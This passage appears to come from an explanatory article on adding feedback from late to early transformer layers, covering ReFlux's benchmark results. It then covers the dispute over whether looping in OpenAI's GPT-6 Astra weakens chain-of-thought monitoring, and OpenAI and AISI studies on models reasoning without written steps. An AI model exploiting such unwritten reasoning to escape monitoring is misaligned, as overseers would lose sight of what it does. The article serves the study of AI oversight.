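Because the stream is a running sum, Δ is the total of all contributions between the two layers. In the two-number example from the start, the stream was (1, 2) after layer 1, with answer B ahead, and (1.5, 0.5) after layer 2, with A ahead. Adding the whole later state to the earlier one gives (2.5, 2.5), a tie. Adding only the difference, (0.5, −1.5), gives (1.5, 0.5), so the earlier layer starts with the revised result.

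Ye and colleagues compared the options on web text, keeping the layers, the strength and the length of the added vector the same. Gemma 3 4B had a perplexity of 23.7 without feedback. Adding the earlier state to itself raised this slightly to 23.9, while adding the full deep state lowered it to 22.8 and adding the difference lowered it to 21.9.

The full method trains a small network, the router, to choose which differences to return, where to add them and how strongly, while the language model stays unchanged. ReFlux can run in two modes. In synchronous mode, the model processes a text once, then again with each token's late results added to that same token's early layers. In streaming mode, it processes the text once and adds each token's late results to the next token's early layers.

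Ye and colleagues report these averages for Gemma 3 1B over ten collections of text and eight benchmarks. HotpotQA, listed separately, contains questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Training-free looping is another group's method for re-running middle layers.

| Method | Arithmetic | Perplexity | Accuracy | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00× | 20.1 | 40.5% | 42.3% |
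| Training-free looping | 1.31× | 20.1 | 41.1% | 42.7% |
| Recirculation | 2.00× | 18.3 | 40.6% | 42.4% |
| ReFlux, streaming | 1.00× | 17.9 | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| ReFlux, synchronous | 2.00× | 17.6 | 42.8% | 47.0% |

We would expect the gain on HotpotQA if some intermediate results normally form too late for the layers that need them. Training a router does not explain all of ReFlux's advantage. In Gemma 3 4B, a router that returned full states raised accuracy on easy science questions from 82.9% to 83.1%, while one that returned differences raised it to 84.9%.

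Recirculation lowered perplexity considerably but barely changed accuracy. With ReFlux, perplexity fell most in Gemma 3 12B, from 32.8 to 22.5. However, the original 12B model had a much higher perplexity than the 4B model's 17.2, even though a larger model in the same family would normally predict text better. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting poorly calibrated probabilities, not from better use of intermediate results.

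Streaming mode changes the one-way constraint more fundamentally than looping does. A result can rise through the layers at one token, enter a low layer at the next and rise again, so a computation that grows with the length of the text no longer has to fit within a fixed number of layers. Mozer and colleagues called for this kind of feedback to track a changing state, but the eight benchmarks did not include long sequences of updates. Raschka describes a related design from August 2026, the Full-bandwidth transformer, which combines the previous token's final state with the new token's embedding. In a one-billion-parameter model, it shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning.

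### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that a technique used in OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra improved its performance but meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. Developers read chains of thought to check what AI agents are doing, so the article suggested that OpenAI had weakened one of its own safeguards.

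Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was accurate, the change might be the worst setback for AI safety and security so far (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might take the approach further even if OpenAI did not.

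Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that reading chains of thought was becoming less reliable, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored.

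Pachocki's reply did not say whether Astra loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but points out that the same statement could describe a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. He argues that looping by itself doesn't hide anything. In his first response to the report, he explained that repeated layers add computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and the model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn's description of looped models as producing only a final answer in readable text is therefore wrong in general.

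A model that does more computation per token may still write fewer reasoning steps. Raschka accepts this but says any more capable model would do the same. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, needs about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to perform similarly. OpenAI's safety report on Astra, called a system card, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly where the written reasoning is shorter and less informative, but this doesn't show that looping is the cause.

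Raschka's argument works for two models of equal depth, since a 32-layer block run twice has no more steps between written tokens than 64 different layers. But Greenblatt's main concern was that a developer might be able to raise the number of passes with little or no further training, as in Huginn, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model requires training a larger one. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) calls this the key uncertainty. Nanbeige's small gain from a third pass suggests that using many passes might not be worthwhile, though results from a model of that size may not apply to Astra.

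It is also unclear how reassuring a factor of two should be. The post quotes Geoffrey Irving, who reports that specialists in circuit complexity expect a limit on depth to help only if it is very low. The post also cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written steps. If that rate held, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

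### Pretraining, architecture and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI published its own measurements in November 2026 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study that Pachocki helped supervise. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has given them a lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. The first finding supports Pachocki's claim that the trend would continue without new designs, since nearly every developer tries to lower perplexity. The second means that architecture also matters, though his reply might have suggested otherwise. The researchers describe the ability to reason without written steps as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

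The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar trend in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

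One of the tests used mathematics problems that a model had to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those estimated to take the student up to about six minutes.

That is nearly a sevenfold increase, close to what the forum post's estimate predicts for doubled depth. But better pretraining could produce the same increase, and the test compares models that differ in much more than their architecture. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to run the same model with different numbers of passes on problems like these.
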